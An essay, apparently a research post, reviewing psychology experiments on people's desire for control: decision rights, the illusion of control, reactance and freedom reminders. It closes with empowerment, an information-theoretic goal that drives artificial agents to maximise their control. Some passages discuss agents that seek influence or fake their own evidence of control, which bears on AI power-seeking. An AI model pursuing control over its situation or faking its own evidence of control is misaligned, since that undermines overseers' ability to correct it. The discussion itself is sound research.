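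Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike letting others interfere, and that a liking for freedom or power has little to do with it. A model based on interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of the first players, depending on the version of the game. Players paid the same premium for a box with no options, which counts against the view that people want options.

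The comparison that rules out freedom is not very precise. In one estimate, for a round with 50 points at stake, overbidding differed between the versions by 0.3 points with a standard error of 4.4, so the comparison could have missed a preference for choosing worth eight points. Neri and Rommeswinkel admit that their measure of interference also picks up anything else that makes people treat the card game differently from a lottery questionnaire, such as the wish to win an auction.

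A dislike of interference doesn't easily explain the delegation experiment either. Participants knew that the advisors were algorithms with no preferences of their own, and they still paid to keep the decision. Under Neri and Rommeswinkel's definition, such an advisor would not be interfering. If the definition were widened to include any outside cause, a dislike of interference would be hard to distinguish from a desire for influence. I suspect that people have both motives, and that the card game mostly brought out the dislike of interference.

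### The experiment nobody ran

In all these experiments, people believed that the influence they were choosing or buying was real. The slot machines separate influence from the number of options, but the students had learned the odds, so their sense of control would have risen and fallen with their actual control. Instrumental divergence, if calculated from what people observe, doesn't separate sensed from actual control either. In the version of the room where somebody has predicted every press, the woman would calculate a divergence of 2 bits despite having no influence over the lights.

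Felt control and the brain's estimate of influence may depend on the same part of the brain. Mistry and Liljeholm cite a study by Liljeholm and colleagues in which activity in an area of the right inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the brain, rose with instrumental divergence. Other researchers have linked the inferior parietal lobule to the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens.

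People in the delegation experiment paid for influence that did not exist, but they may still have wanted real influence. People can act only on what they believe, so someone who wants real influence will also pay for fake influence if she can't tell the difference. To find out which she wants, we would need to know what she would pay for if she knew in advance which influence was real.

Suppose an experimenter will give £100 to one of two charities, and the participant will never learn which. The participant has two buttons, one for each charity. If the buttons are connected, her press decides where the money goes; otherwise a coin toss does. She presses a button either way and sees the same blank screen afterwards. The experimenter asks how much she would pay to have the buttons connected.

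She may prefer one of the charities, so some of her payment could be for the result. The experimenter can account for this in much the same way as Neri and Rommeswinkel did. If it is worth £6 to her that the money goes to her favourite and not the other charity, replacing the coin toss with her own choice is worth £3 for the result alone. Anything she pays above £3 is for deciding. The number of options would not affect her payment, because she has two buttons in both cases.

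If she pays the extra, she wants more than to see a result follow her action. But the felt control she was paying for might come from knowing that she had bought a connection. The test could rule this out only if she forgot the purchase before she pressed the button, and knew when she paid that she would forget it. The experimenter could also offer her unconnected buttons and a screen that would later convince her that she had decided the result. She would pay for the real connection if she wanted influence, or for the screen if she wanted to feel in control later. A small uncertainty would remain, because she might enjoy the moment of purchase.

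Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment comes close to a simpler version of this. In the rounds with power, the first player's choice changed the second player's payoff, but she never found out how. If people valued influence they would never perceive, she should have bid more in those rounds, but she didn't. However, she also didn't know which card the other player preferred, so she could change his payoff but couldn't deliberately raise or lower it. Neri and Rommeswinkel note that this kind of power may not be very satisfying. In the experiment with the charities, the participant would know what each button did.

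Outside the laboratory, people do pay for influence they will never see, for example when they write wills. But a will is mostly about the welfare of one's children, and signing it can bring immediate peace of mind. These are the same two confounds that the experiment would have to remove.

Even a clear result would be about the learned desires of adults, and their inborn trigger might still respond to the convincing screen.

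The main practical obstacle with human participants is that they can't forget a purchase on demand. With an artificial agent, the experimenter could delete the record of the purchase and tell the agent beforehand. An agent that still gave up reward for the real connection would be planning for influence, regardless of the signal used to train it.

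## Feeling in control without being in control

People sometimes feel in control when they have no influence, and sometimes fail to notice influence they do have. Psychologists have produced both mistakes in the laboratory. Some experiments manipulate what people believe about their situation, and others manipulate the much faster process by which the brain recognises the results of its own movements. These mistakes are evidence about what triggers the autonomy drive, because a drive that somehow rewarded influence itself would not respond to a false impression of influence.

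### Picking your own lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. She predicted that people would have this illusion when a game of chance resembled a game of skill. In one of her studies, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. They bet more when the opponent seemed nervous, although the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

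Her best-known study was a lottery among office workers. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player and cost a dollar. Twenty-seven participants picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one that somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

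A resale price is only an indirect measure of belief. People who don't think their ticket is more likely to win may still ask for more because they like the player on the card, or because they would regret selling a ticket they had picked if it won. Ten of the people who picked their card and five of the others at first refused to sell, which makes the average prices hard to interpret.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) measured the belief more directly and found that choosing between equally good options rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When it did, some of them already believed that the options were not equally good. This agrees with Shoval and colleagues' experiment, in which students enjoyed choosing their own boxes without reporting significantly more control. Choosing between identical options apparently does little to make people feel in control.

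### How much does the button do?

A better method is to let people act and then ask how much difference they made. The correct answer depends on contingency:

contingency = chance of the event if you act − chance of the event if you don't

*The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control* (Penton, Wang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with someone who claps her hands in a rainstorm. A raindrop hits her every time she claps, but one would have hit her anyway, so the contingency between clapping and being hit is zero.

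In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button that they could press or leave alone, and asked how much control it gave them over a light. Students who were not depressed tended to overestimate their control, particularly when the light came on often, even if pressing the button made no difference. Depressed students seemed to judge their control more accurately, as The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* recounts. This became the theory of depressive realism, which Leotti and colleagues repeat.

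That part of the result has not held up. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with improved measures and found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms were less prone to the illusion. Depression may instead be related to how much people look forward to having control. Romaniuk and colleagues found that the prospect of choosing activated the ventral striatum less in participants who had some depressive symptoms but no diagnosis.

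The failed replication concerns depression and leaves open how people without depression judge control. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* treats the rate of reward as one source of perceived control, along with choice and contingency. If that is right, a run of good luck could produce some of the same feeling as real influence, and an autonomy drive that responded to the feeling would reward people for being lucky.

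Most experiments on the illusion of control give people no control at all, so any mistake has to be an overestimate. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore avoided this in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (2011) by varying how often a mouse click changed the colour of a screen. According to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), people overestimated their control when clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicks worked 85% of the time, and were about right when every click worked.

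Journals have since retracted other papers by Gino, and Moore says on the website Many Co-Authors that she handled all the data for this one. He adds that a direct replication of the second of the three studies largely reproduced the results.

If the results hold, people judge their own control poorly but are not generally optimistic about it. This weakens the idea that we evolved to overestimate our influence because doing so keeps us trying. It doesn't refute the idea, because people did overestimate their control when they had little of it, which is when they would most need encouragement.

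People can also influence something without feeling that they do. In 1853 Michael Faraday showed that when tables seemed to move by themselves at séances, the people sitting around them were pushing them without any sense of doing so.

### The stop button that nobody pressed

In the experiments in David Glass and Jerome Singer's *Urban Stress* (1972), participants worked through bursts of loud noise at unpredictable times. The experimenter told some of them that they could end the noise by pressing a button, but that he would prefer them not to. Those who never pressed it heard as much noise as participants who had no button, but afterwards they kept trying longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer mistakes when proofreading.

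Since nobody in this group pressed the button, a dummy button would have had the same effect as a working one. Their belief that they could stop the noise must have helped them, because the noise was otherwise the same.

If the button worked, the participants had real control. They could have stopped the noise, so their decision not to press the button made a difference. The experiment therefore separates having control from using it, but it doesn't show that the feeling of control can replace the real thing. To separate believing you have control from having it, we have to imagine a dummy button that the participants think works.

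The button may also have helped for a reason unrelated to control, because participants who had one knew that the noise would never become worse than they were willing to bear. A guarantee that the noise would stay at the same volume might have comforted them as much without giving them any control. As with the rats that could escape a shock, the benefit was relief from stress, and the experimenters did not ask what participants would have given up to get a button.

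### How the brain recognises its own actions

Beliefs about control can take minutes to form. A second process works within a fraction of a second of each movement and contributes to the sense of agency. The usual account is the comparator model, on which the brain compares the results it predicted with the results it senses. Suppose a woman presses a switch to turn on a lamp:

1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her finger. It also sends a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to circuits that predict the results of movements.
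2. Those circuits predict what she is about to sense, such as pressure on her fingertip and then light from the direction of the lamp.
3. The actual sensations arrive from her finger and her eyes.
4. Her brain compares them with the prediction. If they match closely in time and place, it attributes the light to her own action. If the light comes from the wrong direction or half a second late, the attribution weakens.

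Hermann von Helmholtz used a similar idea in the nineteenth century to explain why the world doesn't seem to jump when we move our eyes. The brain can use the command it sent to the eye muscles to discount the resulting movement of the image.

None of these steps checks whether the finger caused the light. In version three of the room, where somebody has predicted every press, the comparison gives the same result as it would if the woman's buttons worked.

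The model has gaps. A perfect match leaves no difference between prediction and sensation, and it isn't obvious how the absence of a signal could produce a feeling of control. A close match can't be enough on its own, either. If the lamp has no bulb and the woman knows it, she correctly predicts every time that nothing will happen, yet she has no control over the light. A trigger built on this comparison would have to require, at least, that the brain had sent a command and that something then happened. People also work out afterwards what they must have done from whatever clues are available, much as they would for somebody else's actions.

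### Flashes, dots and worthless coins

If the brain rewards a match between prediction and result, people should repeat actions that have an immediate effect even when the effect is useless. Karsh and Eitam (2015), in *I control therefore I do*, tested this by asking participants to press four keys as randomly as possible. In one group, as Penton and colleagues describe it, the keys produced an effect on the screen 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Participants pressed the more effective keys faster and more often. In two other groups, all the keys had the same chance of an effect (90% in one group, zero in the other), and participants did not favour any key.

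*How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026) reports a similar bias in 55 students. A red or blue circle appeared, and each student was told to press one of two keys at random. Certain combinations of colour and key made the circle flash white for a tenth of a second. Random choices would have produced a flash about half the time, but the average was 68%. The 30 students who could later name the right combinations produced flashes on 78% of trials, and the other 25 on 56%, which was only just distinguishable from chance.

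The students may have been testing a rule they had half noticed, or they may have been bored and liked the flashes. Experiments that delay the flash answer part of this objection, since a late flash is as bright as an immediate one. In another of Karsh's experiments, students pressed a key only 4 milliseconds faster (560 against 564) when the flash came at once than when it came 600 milliseconds later. *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship* also reports faster responses after immediate effects than after delayed ones. But both comparisons measured speed, so they don't show that people would still choose the flashing key if the other key flashed after a delay.

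Another question is whether this works like an ordinary reward. In *The Differential Impact of a Response's Effectiveness and its Monetary Value* (Karsh, Hemed and colleagues, 2020), participants "stamped" coloured circles as they fell down a screen. In some groups, a correct press turned the circle into a picture of a coin, either an Israeli shekel, worth about 30 US cents, or an agora, worth a third of a cent and no longer in circulation. When nobody had mentioned payment, participants responded in 451 milliseconds on average if they saw the agora and 458 if they saw the shekel. Those whose presses changed nothing took 474, and those whose presses produced a plain white flash were fastest at 440.

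A useless effect sped people up, and a picture of a more valuable coin didn't speed them up further. But the results were inconsistent when participants expected to keep the money. In two follow-up experiments, they responded equally fast for shekels and agorot, but about 40 milliseconds more slowly than participants who saw no effect. Karsh and colleagues suspect that some participants slowed down to avoid mistakes. They interpret the equal speeds as evidence that the motor system responds to whether an action has an effect, not to how valuable the effect is. They also cite a study in which people with major depression, which often dulls the response to rewards, sped up at least as much as healthy people when their actions had effects.

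If that is right, some of this reinforcement may have little to do with wanting anything. A system that tunes movements would benefit from strengthening those that work as predicted, just as practice improves a tennis serve. People's bias in choosing keys is better evidence of a drive, but it also depends more on their knowing what the keys do.

In all these experiments, participants had real but trivial influence, such as making the circle flash. Penton and colleagues came closer to testing fake influence by adding stray dots that the computer produced whatever the participant did. They timed half of these dots to appear just after a key press, when the participant could easily think she had caused them. As in the earlier experiment, the four keys had different chances of producing a dot, from zero to 90%.

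Without stray dots, participants pressed the most effective key about 10 milliseconds faster than the key that did nothing. When stray dots appeared on 60% or 90% of trials, there was no reliable difference, as one would expect if the motor system responds to how much control a key really gives. But when they appeared on 30% of trials, participants pressed the key that did nothing fastest, which the theory doesn't predict.

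Participants' choice of key gave no evidence that contingency mattered. They pressed the most effective key 26.1% of the time and the useless one 24.7%, and stray dots did not significantly change this pattern. People may choose keys by how often something follows a press, regardless of whether it would have happened anyway. But these preferences were so weak that the experiment could easily have missed an effect of contingency.

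### Paying for a skill that made no difference

*Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* provides the clearest case of people valuing control they didn't have. Participants saw a grid of squares in shades of two colours. In the skill version, they had to find the brightest square within one colour, while in the guessing version they only had to pick the correct colour. They believed that finding the right square or colour would win them money, but the computer had fixed the results in advance so that they won half the time in both versions.

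Participants said they had much more influence in the skill version. They were also happier after a win there, compared with a loss, and the difference in pride was even larger. The true odds were the same and participants had a choice in both versions, so neither the odds nor merely having a choice can explain these results.

The researchers scanned 39 people during the task. Before anyone had won anything, the cue for the skill version produced more activity in the ventral striatum than the cue for guessing. When the results appeared, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, was more active after skill trials than after guesses, and more active after wins than after losses. It was most active after wins that participants credited to their own skill. Romaniuk and colleagues found stronger responses in several regions to rewards that people had chosen than to rewards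 they had passively received.

The same region also becomes active when people think about themselves, so the scans alone cannot establish that perceived control is rewarding. The money people gave up for it is better evidence. In a further study, 50 participants chose between the two versions, which offered different sums. The median participant gave up about €0.23 for the skill version, while the options she picked were typically worth a little over a euro. Most participants preferred the skill version even after the researchers adjusted for each person's perceived odds of winning, which may have been higher in that version.

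Participants may not have been paying for control. The skill version offered a chance to feel competent, and those whose pride responded more strongly to that version were also more likely to choose it. Deci and Ryan treat competence and autonomy as separate needs. Searching for the brightest square may also have been more interesting than guessing.

The experiment shows that something people value depends on how much influence they think they have. They had no actual influence in either version, so actual influence cannot explain why they preferred one.

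### When people know that it isn't real

The participants thought their skill affected the results. If they had known the results were fixed, they might have stopped paying for the skill version, or it might have continued to feel better for no good reason.

Karsh's account suggests that both could happen in the same person. How fast people move seems to depend mostly on whether the movement's effect arrives at the right time and place, while which action they choose depends more on what they know. If so, someone who knew her button was a dummy might still press it a little faster when a light followed, but would have less reason to choose it over a working one. None of the experiments tested this by telling people outright that their control was fake.

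Video games look like a natural test, since players know that the world on the screen doesn't exist. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski found that people enjoyed a game more, and were keener to play again, if it made them feel autonomous and competent. Karsh and Eitam also suggest that the reward from control may help explain why people spend so long on arcade games.

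A player's control over a game is real. The dragon is fictional, but what the player does with the controller determines whether it dies, and if she is playing against a friend, she can really beat him. A game resembles version one of the room, where every button works its own light, with images on a screen in place of the lights. The popularity of games shows that people enjoy influencing things of no importance, as the white flashes had already suggested.

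Version three is like an older sister handing her little brother an unplugged controller while the computer or another player plays the game. He may be delighted as long as the figure on the screen seems to obey him. Once he notices that his controller is unplugged, he usually wants the one that works.

Adults can react in much the same way. In 2012, many players of *Mass Effect 3* protested that its ending hardly depended on the decisions they had made over three long games. They had already enjoyed the feeling of shaping the story for dozens of hours. If that feeling had been all they wanted, they would have had little to complain about. The ending annoyed people for other reasons too, so this is only an anecdote, but like the unplugged controller, it suggests that people want real influence as well as the feeling of it.

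Games may still satisfy part of the desire for control. Unlike most jobs, they respond at once, usually make clear what a player's actions achieved, and let her try again when she fails. Enjoying a game is weak evidence that it satisfies this desire, though, because a hungry person can enjoy chewing gum and stay hungry. If games met the same need as control over one's own life, an evening of play should leave people less eager for control elsewhere, just as having plenty of choice made people strive less for power in Inesi's experiments. Researchers could test this by comparing people who had played a game with people who had watched a recording of it. They could also give a third group controllers that don't work, and tell only half of that group that the controllers have no effect.

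### The fuel gauge

A driver decides when to stop for petrol by looking at the fuel gauge. If the needle sticks at full, he drives on happily until the engine dies. Someone who watched him only before the breakdown might conclude that he wanted the needle to point to full and didn't care about the petrol. But if the driver learned that the gauge was broken, he would check the tank, which would show that he cared about the petrol.

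Most of the experiments on felt control end before the breakdown. They show fairly well that the feeling of control, and the pride and relief that go with it, depend on an internal estimate. The estimate draws on timing, how often things go well and beliefs about skill, and an experimenter can raise it even when the person has no influence. That supports the view that the autonomy drive's trigger also depends on an estimate, though it is less clear which one. It could be the fast comparison of predicted and actual sensations, which a well-timed flash can satisfy, or a slower judgement that changes when people learn the truth.

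Like the payments in the delegation experiment, the payments for the skill version cannot show whether people want real influence or only the feeling of it, because the participants believed that their skill worked. The boy with the unplugged controller shows more about what he wants when he reaches for the working one. The unplugged controller had presumably satisfied his trigger a moment earlier, and it might still satisfy a cruder trigger. He wants the working controller because he has come to care about what happens in the game. Another child might prefer never to look at the cable, and an artificial agent that could fake its own evidence of control might be built to avoid checking too.

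## What sets off human resistance to control, and what calms it

The losses of control that people resist, and the things that make them stop resisting, are also evidence about what the autonomy drive responds to.

### A sign over the blue button

The standard account of this resistance is reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. Suppose the woman in the room with four buttons arrives one morning to find a sign that forbids her to press the blue one. According to the theory, her resistance develops in steps:

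1. She believes that she is free to press the blue button. If she had always thought it was off limits, the sign would take nothing from her.
2. She notices the sign and sees it as a threat to that freedom.
3. She feels reactance. She gets angry, thinks of objections to the sign, and finds the blue button more attractive than before.
4. She tries to restore her freedom, either directly, by pressing the button, or through a substitute, such as breaking a different rule.

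The first two steps depend on perception alone. If somebody had secretly cut the wire behind the blue button and put up no sign, she would have lost her influence over the blue light without feeling any reactance. With the sign up and the wire intact, she is annoyed even though she can still turn on the light. The third step is mental, and it can follow an imagined loss as easily as a real one.

Her actions in the fourth step can change the world, but her satisfaction may still depend on what she perceives. If breaking a different rule makes her feel better even though the blue button is still banned, she apparently cares about more than that one option, and perhaps mostly about the feeling of control. But whoever put up the sign may hesitate to put up another after seeing her defiance, so breaking a different rule can protect her future options without restoring this one.

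Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the wording of messages. A leaflet telling readers that they must stop drinking threatens their freedom more than one suggesting that they consider stopping. In *Message effects on psychological reactance*, Li and Shi (2026) combined 33 studies and found that threatening language had an average correlation of 0.20 with reactance, 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance.

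*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. PsyPost, reporting on the paper, explains that people may restore a threatened freedom by ignoring the message or by doing the forbidden thing to prove they still can.

A leaflet cannot stop anybody from drinking, so readers had the same options whichever version they got, and their actual options cannot explain why their reactions differed. What they believed their options were might explain it, because people who give orders sometimes enforce them. The blunt version is also ruder, and people get angry at rudeness whether or not it threatens their freedom.

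### "But you are free to refuse"

If a threat to freedom provokes resistance, a reminder of freedom might reduce it. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, tested this on 80 people walking alone through a French shopping mall. A neatly dressed young man or woman asked each of them for some coins for the bus, and also told half of them, "But you are free to accept or to refuse."

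Of the 40 people who heard the plain request, 4 gave money, compared with 19 of the 40 who heard the extra sentence. Those who gave also gave more after the extra sentence, an average of 7.05 francs compared with 3.25, when a bus ticket cost 6.80. The extra sentence gave people no new options, since everyone could already give or walk on, and presumably knew it.

In his 2013 review of 42 studies, Carpenter concluded that telling people they were free to refuse a request doubled the chance they would agree, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*. The exact words did not matter much, but the effect was weaker when the request was not made face to face.

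A later analysis, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and estimated an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. This is smaller than the bus-fare experiment's effect, which was about 1.2 by the usual conversion. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and their combined estimate was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40.

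Suppose that 30% of people would say yes without the sentence. An effect of 0.44 would raise this to about 49%, while an effect of 0.11 would raise it to about 34%. The interval for the seven better studies runs from about 24% to 47%, so the sentence could put people off slightly or work nearly as well as the full set of studies suggests. Fillon and colleagues estimate that about 6% of experiments like these would produce a statistically significant result, compared with the 5% expected by chance if the sentence did nothing. Pascual, who helped to introduce the technique, co-wrote this analysis, which makes its unfavorable findings more credible.

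There are also doubts about Guéguen's other work. Darnon and Klein (2019), the editors of the *International Review of Social Psychology*, reported on an investigation of six of his papers in their journal. The investigators found errors in all six, including two on telling people that they are free. They judged that the errors in one of these two made its findings potentially unreliable, and recommended only a correction for the other. The editors retracted none of the six.

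In 2025 another journal retracted five of Guéguen's papers, two of them on whether touching people makes them more likely to grant a request. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) notes that his university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. Neither journal examined or retracted the paper on the bus-fare experiment, but it is hard to put much trust in a small experiment with such a large effect.

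A different team also got the technique to work, which is the best reason to take it seriously. In *Free to Say No* (2017), Farley, Kelly and colleagues asked people either to complete a survey or to lend a stranger their phone for a call. In both experiments, significantly more people agreed when the request included "feel free to say no". *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free* reports two further experiments, with 120 and 1,292 participants, in which reminding people of their freedom made them more likely to agree to donate. The technique probably works at least sometimes, but with a smaller effect than the early results suggested.

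### Freedom or good manners

Even if the sentence works, it may not work by making people feel free. Guéguen and Pascual suggest that it might produce a feeling of freedom, make people feel more responsible for helping, lead them to see the decision as their own and not as a response to pressure, or make them feel guilty about refusing.

Politeness is another possible explanation. Somebody who acknowledges that you can refuse seems considerate, and people like to help considerate strangers. This would explain the larger gifts better than reactance does. Removing a threat to a passer-by's freedom removes a reason to refuse, but it gives her no obvious reason to pay the whole fare. However, only four people gave anything after the plain request, so the comparison of amounts is unreliable.

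The technique works better face to face, which could be because manners matter more in person. But people also feel more pressure in person, and a reminder of freedom should help most when the pressure is strongest, so that could explain the difference too.

One experiment replaced the spoken reminder with the word "liberty" on the experimenter's T-shirt. This increased compliance, but a picture of the Statue of Liberty did not. The researchers saw the result as evidence against the idea that the reminder works by being polite, since wearing a T-shirt is not a polite gesture. But if thoughts of freedom are enough to increase compliance, it is odd that the picture did not prompt them.

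In *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?*, Pascual, Salanova and colleagues found that people gave much the same reasons for donating to charity or refusing in every version of the request. If the reminder had made people feel noticeably freer, we might expect some of them to mention it, though people often don't know why they agreed to something.

The most direct test is to ask people how free they feel. Psychologists did this after asking participants to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would take the phones out of the room. Most people say they would rather refuse this request, yet most agree to it. In earlier experiments of this kind, telling participants they could refuse without penalty did not make them feel freer to refuse.

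In a later experiment at two American universities, all 323 participants heard that they had the right to refuse to hand over their phones, and half also heard words they could use, such as "I'd rather not". Those who heard the words felt slightly freer to refuse, averaging 4.83 on a seven-point scale against 4.51 for the others. 78% of them handed over their phones, compared with 83% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

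Many participants seem to have already known they were allowed to refuse, but to have held back because refusing was awkward. A polite way out helped a little because it made refusing less awkward. The result also shows that agreeing to a request is a poor measure of how free someone feels. A person may hand over her phone because she feels free and wants to help, or because she feels trapped and can't think of a graceful way to refuse.

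### Freedom from others and power over them

A person can also satisfy her wish for control by gaining actual control. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) asked what kind of control she needs. A powerful position can give her influence over other people, and it can free her from their influence. A head teacher, for instance, can set the timetable for forty teachers, none of whom can set hers. Lammers and colleagues call freedom from other people's influence "autonomy", which is narrower than Deci and Ryan's idea of autonomy as endorsing what one does.

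Lammers and colleagues ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, using both experiments and surveys. The autonomy people felt in their position predicted their desire for power, and gaining autonomy reduced that desire. Neither was true of influence over others. The researchers conclude that people want power to control their own lives rather than other people.

This helps explain Inesi's finding that choice can substitute for power, since choosing for oneself gives a person autonomy without giving her authority over anybody. Inesi and her colleagues also found, as they had predicted, that people who already had either power or choice gained less from receiving the other. The Association for Psychological Science explains that a company could make a junior employee more content with her position by letting her choose her projects or how she works. The card players who overbid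 for decision rights to stop somebody else choosing for them fit the same pattern.

If the drive were for as much causal influence as possible, gaining influence over other people should have partly satisfied it. Apparently the woman in the room wants to control her own four lights and has little interest in the lights next door. That narrows down what kind of influence people want, but it doesn't tell us whether they want influence, options or a feeling of control, because someone nobody can overrule has more influence over her own life, more options she can take without permission and, usually, a stronger sense of control. Lammers and colleagues studied how people *experienced* power, so it may have been the feeling of autonomy that reduced their desire for more power.

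Influence over others also brings work, which may keep some people from enjoying it. A new manager, for example, has to settle her team's quarrels and answer for its mistakes. It is unclear how long autonomy would keep anyone satisfied. A farmer who wants only to be left alone may be content with a few fields, but once he suspects that the council plans to build a road through them, he has a reason to want power over the council.

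### Mice that undid the experimenter's work

Politeness cannot explain why mice would resist control, because mice don't follow social rules of that kind. *Behavior of captive white-footed mice* (Kavanau, 1967) describes wild mice that ran as far as 31 kilometres in 24 hours on exercise wheels. Rodents also seem to enjoy running in a motor-driven wheel that they can start and stop by pressing levers.

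According to a well-known account, Kavanau's mice undid changes he made, even when they chose the same state themselves at other times. For example, they would stop a wheel he had started but run in one they had started themselves. If this account is right, the relevant difference was whether the mouse or the experimenter had made the change. The mice weren't objecting to the wheel's motion itself, and the number of options doesn't explain their behavior, because they had the same levers in both cases.

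A drive for causal influence would explain well why a mouse presses a lever to stop a wheel that started by itself, because doing so makes the wheel's state depend on the mouse's action again. A drive for felt control would also explain it, because the mouse's brain predicts that the wheel will stop when the mouse presses the lever, but did not predict that the wheel would start.

More ordinary explanations are also possible. A wheel that suddenly starts may frighten a mouse, and a mouse that wanted to run an hour ago may want to rest now.

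An experimenter could separate these explanations with a start lever that did nothing, a stop lever that worked, and a motor that started the wheel at random times. Sometimes the wheel would happen to start just after a mouse pressed the start lever. At other times it would start a few seconds later, when the mouse presumably still wanted to run but its press no longer seemed to have started the wheel. If the mouse let the wheel run in the first case and stopped it in the second, it would be responding to the appearance of having caused the start. If it stopped the wheel equally often in both cases, that appearance would not be enough to calm the mouse, and fright would become a more likely explanation.

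### What a reassurance is worth to someone who knows more

Even if hearing "you are free to refuse" calms people, the same words might not calm an agent that knew more about its situation, because a reassurance is partly evidence about that situation.

Imagine that a woman thinks there is an even chance that the stranger asking her for coins will take a refusal badly. Of the strangers who would take it well, 80% add that she is free to refuse, and of those who would take it badly, 20% do. Once she hears the sentence, the chance that this stranger will take a refusal well is:

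(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So she has good reason to relax. She has the same formal options as before, but she has learned that one of them will probably be less bad for her than she feared.

If she knew that the stranger worked for a charity that trained all its fundraisers to say the sentence, she would learn nothing from hearing it, and her estimate would stay at 0.5. If she had just watched him insult three people who refused, she would hardly believe him. The same words can fail to reassure someone with the same desires if she knows more about the situation.

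Different things would calm a well-informed agent, depending on what it wants. If it wants options, it will check whether it can actually refuse and what would happen to it if it did. If it wants causal influence, even a guaranteed right to refuse may not be enough. For example, a company might let employees vote freely on an office move after it has already signed the lease. An employee who cared about influence would object to the vote once she learned about the lease, even though she could still vote either way.

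If an agent wants to feel in control and that feeling is a belief, the vote will no longer provide it once the agent learns about the lease, though perhaps it still will if the feeling is a cruder signal. People can have both reactions at once, as when a patient finds a doctor's manner soothing while doubting what he tells her.

Soothing words also don't change what an agent has learned to want. The girl who grew up wanting her own workshop may feel calmer when the landlord evicting her says she is free, and still call a lawyer that afternoon. The bus-fare experiment could not have revealed this kind of conflict, because its participants had only a few seconds to decide about a small sum of money, and they had no long-standing plans for it.

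## Artificial agents that maximise control, and what they do when the evidence can be faked

Psychologists have to infer what people want from what they do and say. An artificial agent's goal is easier to examine because a programmer wrote it. We can calculate which situations the agent will prefer, including those where its evidence of control is false.

### Control in bits

The best-known goal of this kind is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions could determine what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, credit it to a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. Empowerment was based on the idea that getting rich, leading a gang and staying healthy all give a creature more control over its surroundings.

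Empowerment treats acting as a way of sending messages. As Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain, an action is a signal that the agent sends into the world, and its next observation is the signal it receives. If the observation reliably identifies the action, the agent has a lot of control. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information it can carry:

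empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors read afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that it takes each action a. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how many bits the reading gives about the action. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the uncertainty about the reading before we know the action minus the uncertainty left after we know it. The "max" means we take the largest value of I(A; S′) over all possible p(a).

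Suppose the woman in the room must press exactly one of her four buttons, and each turns on a different light. If she presses each button a quarter of the time, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which light will come on, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four equally likely lights. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other set of probabilities for the buttons gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons turn on the same light, she sees the same thing whichever she presses, and her empowerment is 0 bits.

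Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. So if the woman may also leave the buttons alone, her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in the first room and 1 bit in the second.

If she pressed only the blue button for years, her actual presses would carry no information, but her empowerment would still be 2 bits, because the maximum covers everything she could do. Empowerment resembles her option set in this respect, except that it ignores differences between options whose results she can't tell apart.

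Empowerment is also closely related to instrumental divergence, the measure Mistry and Liljeholm used for their slot machines, which is the same mutual information calculated with every action equally likely. The two measures are equal for those machines and for the four working buttons, but they differ if three of the buttons work the red light and the fourth works the blue one. Instrumental divergence is then 0.81 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit, because pressing the fourth button half the time maximises the mutual information.

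### Dead buttons and matching lights

Salge and colleagues note that early work on empowerment assumed the agent could see the whole state of the world. Empowerment then measures the agent's influence over the world. If the agent's sensors are limited, empowerment measures its influence over the part of the world it perceives, which can differ completely from its influence over the world as a whole.

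If the buttons are disconnected and the woman wears goggles that show her the matching light whenever she presses one, her presses still determine what she sees. Her empowerment at the sensors therefore remains 2 bits, even though she has no influence over the actual lights.

In version three of the room, where somebody predicted her presses, her presses don't affect what she sees, so her true empowerment is 0 bits, even at the sensors. But as with instrumental divergence, she would get 2 bits by estimating it from her record of presses and lights.

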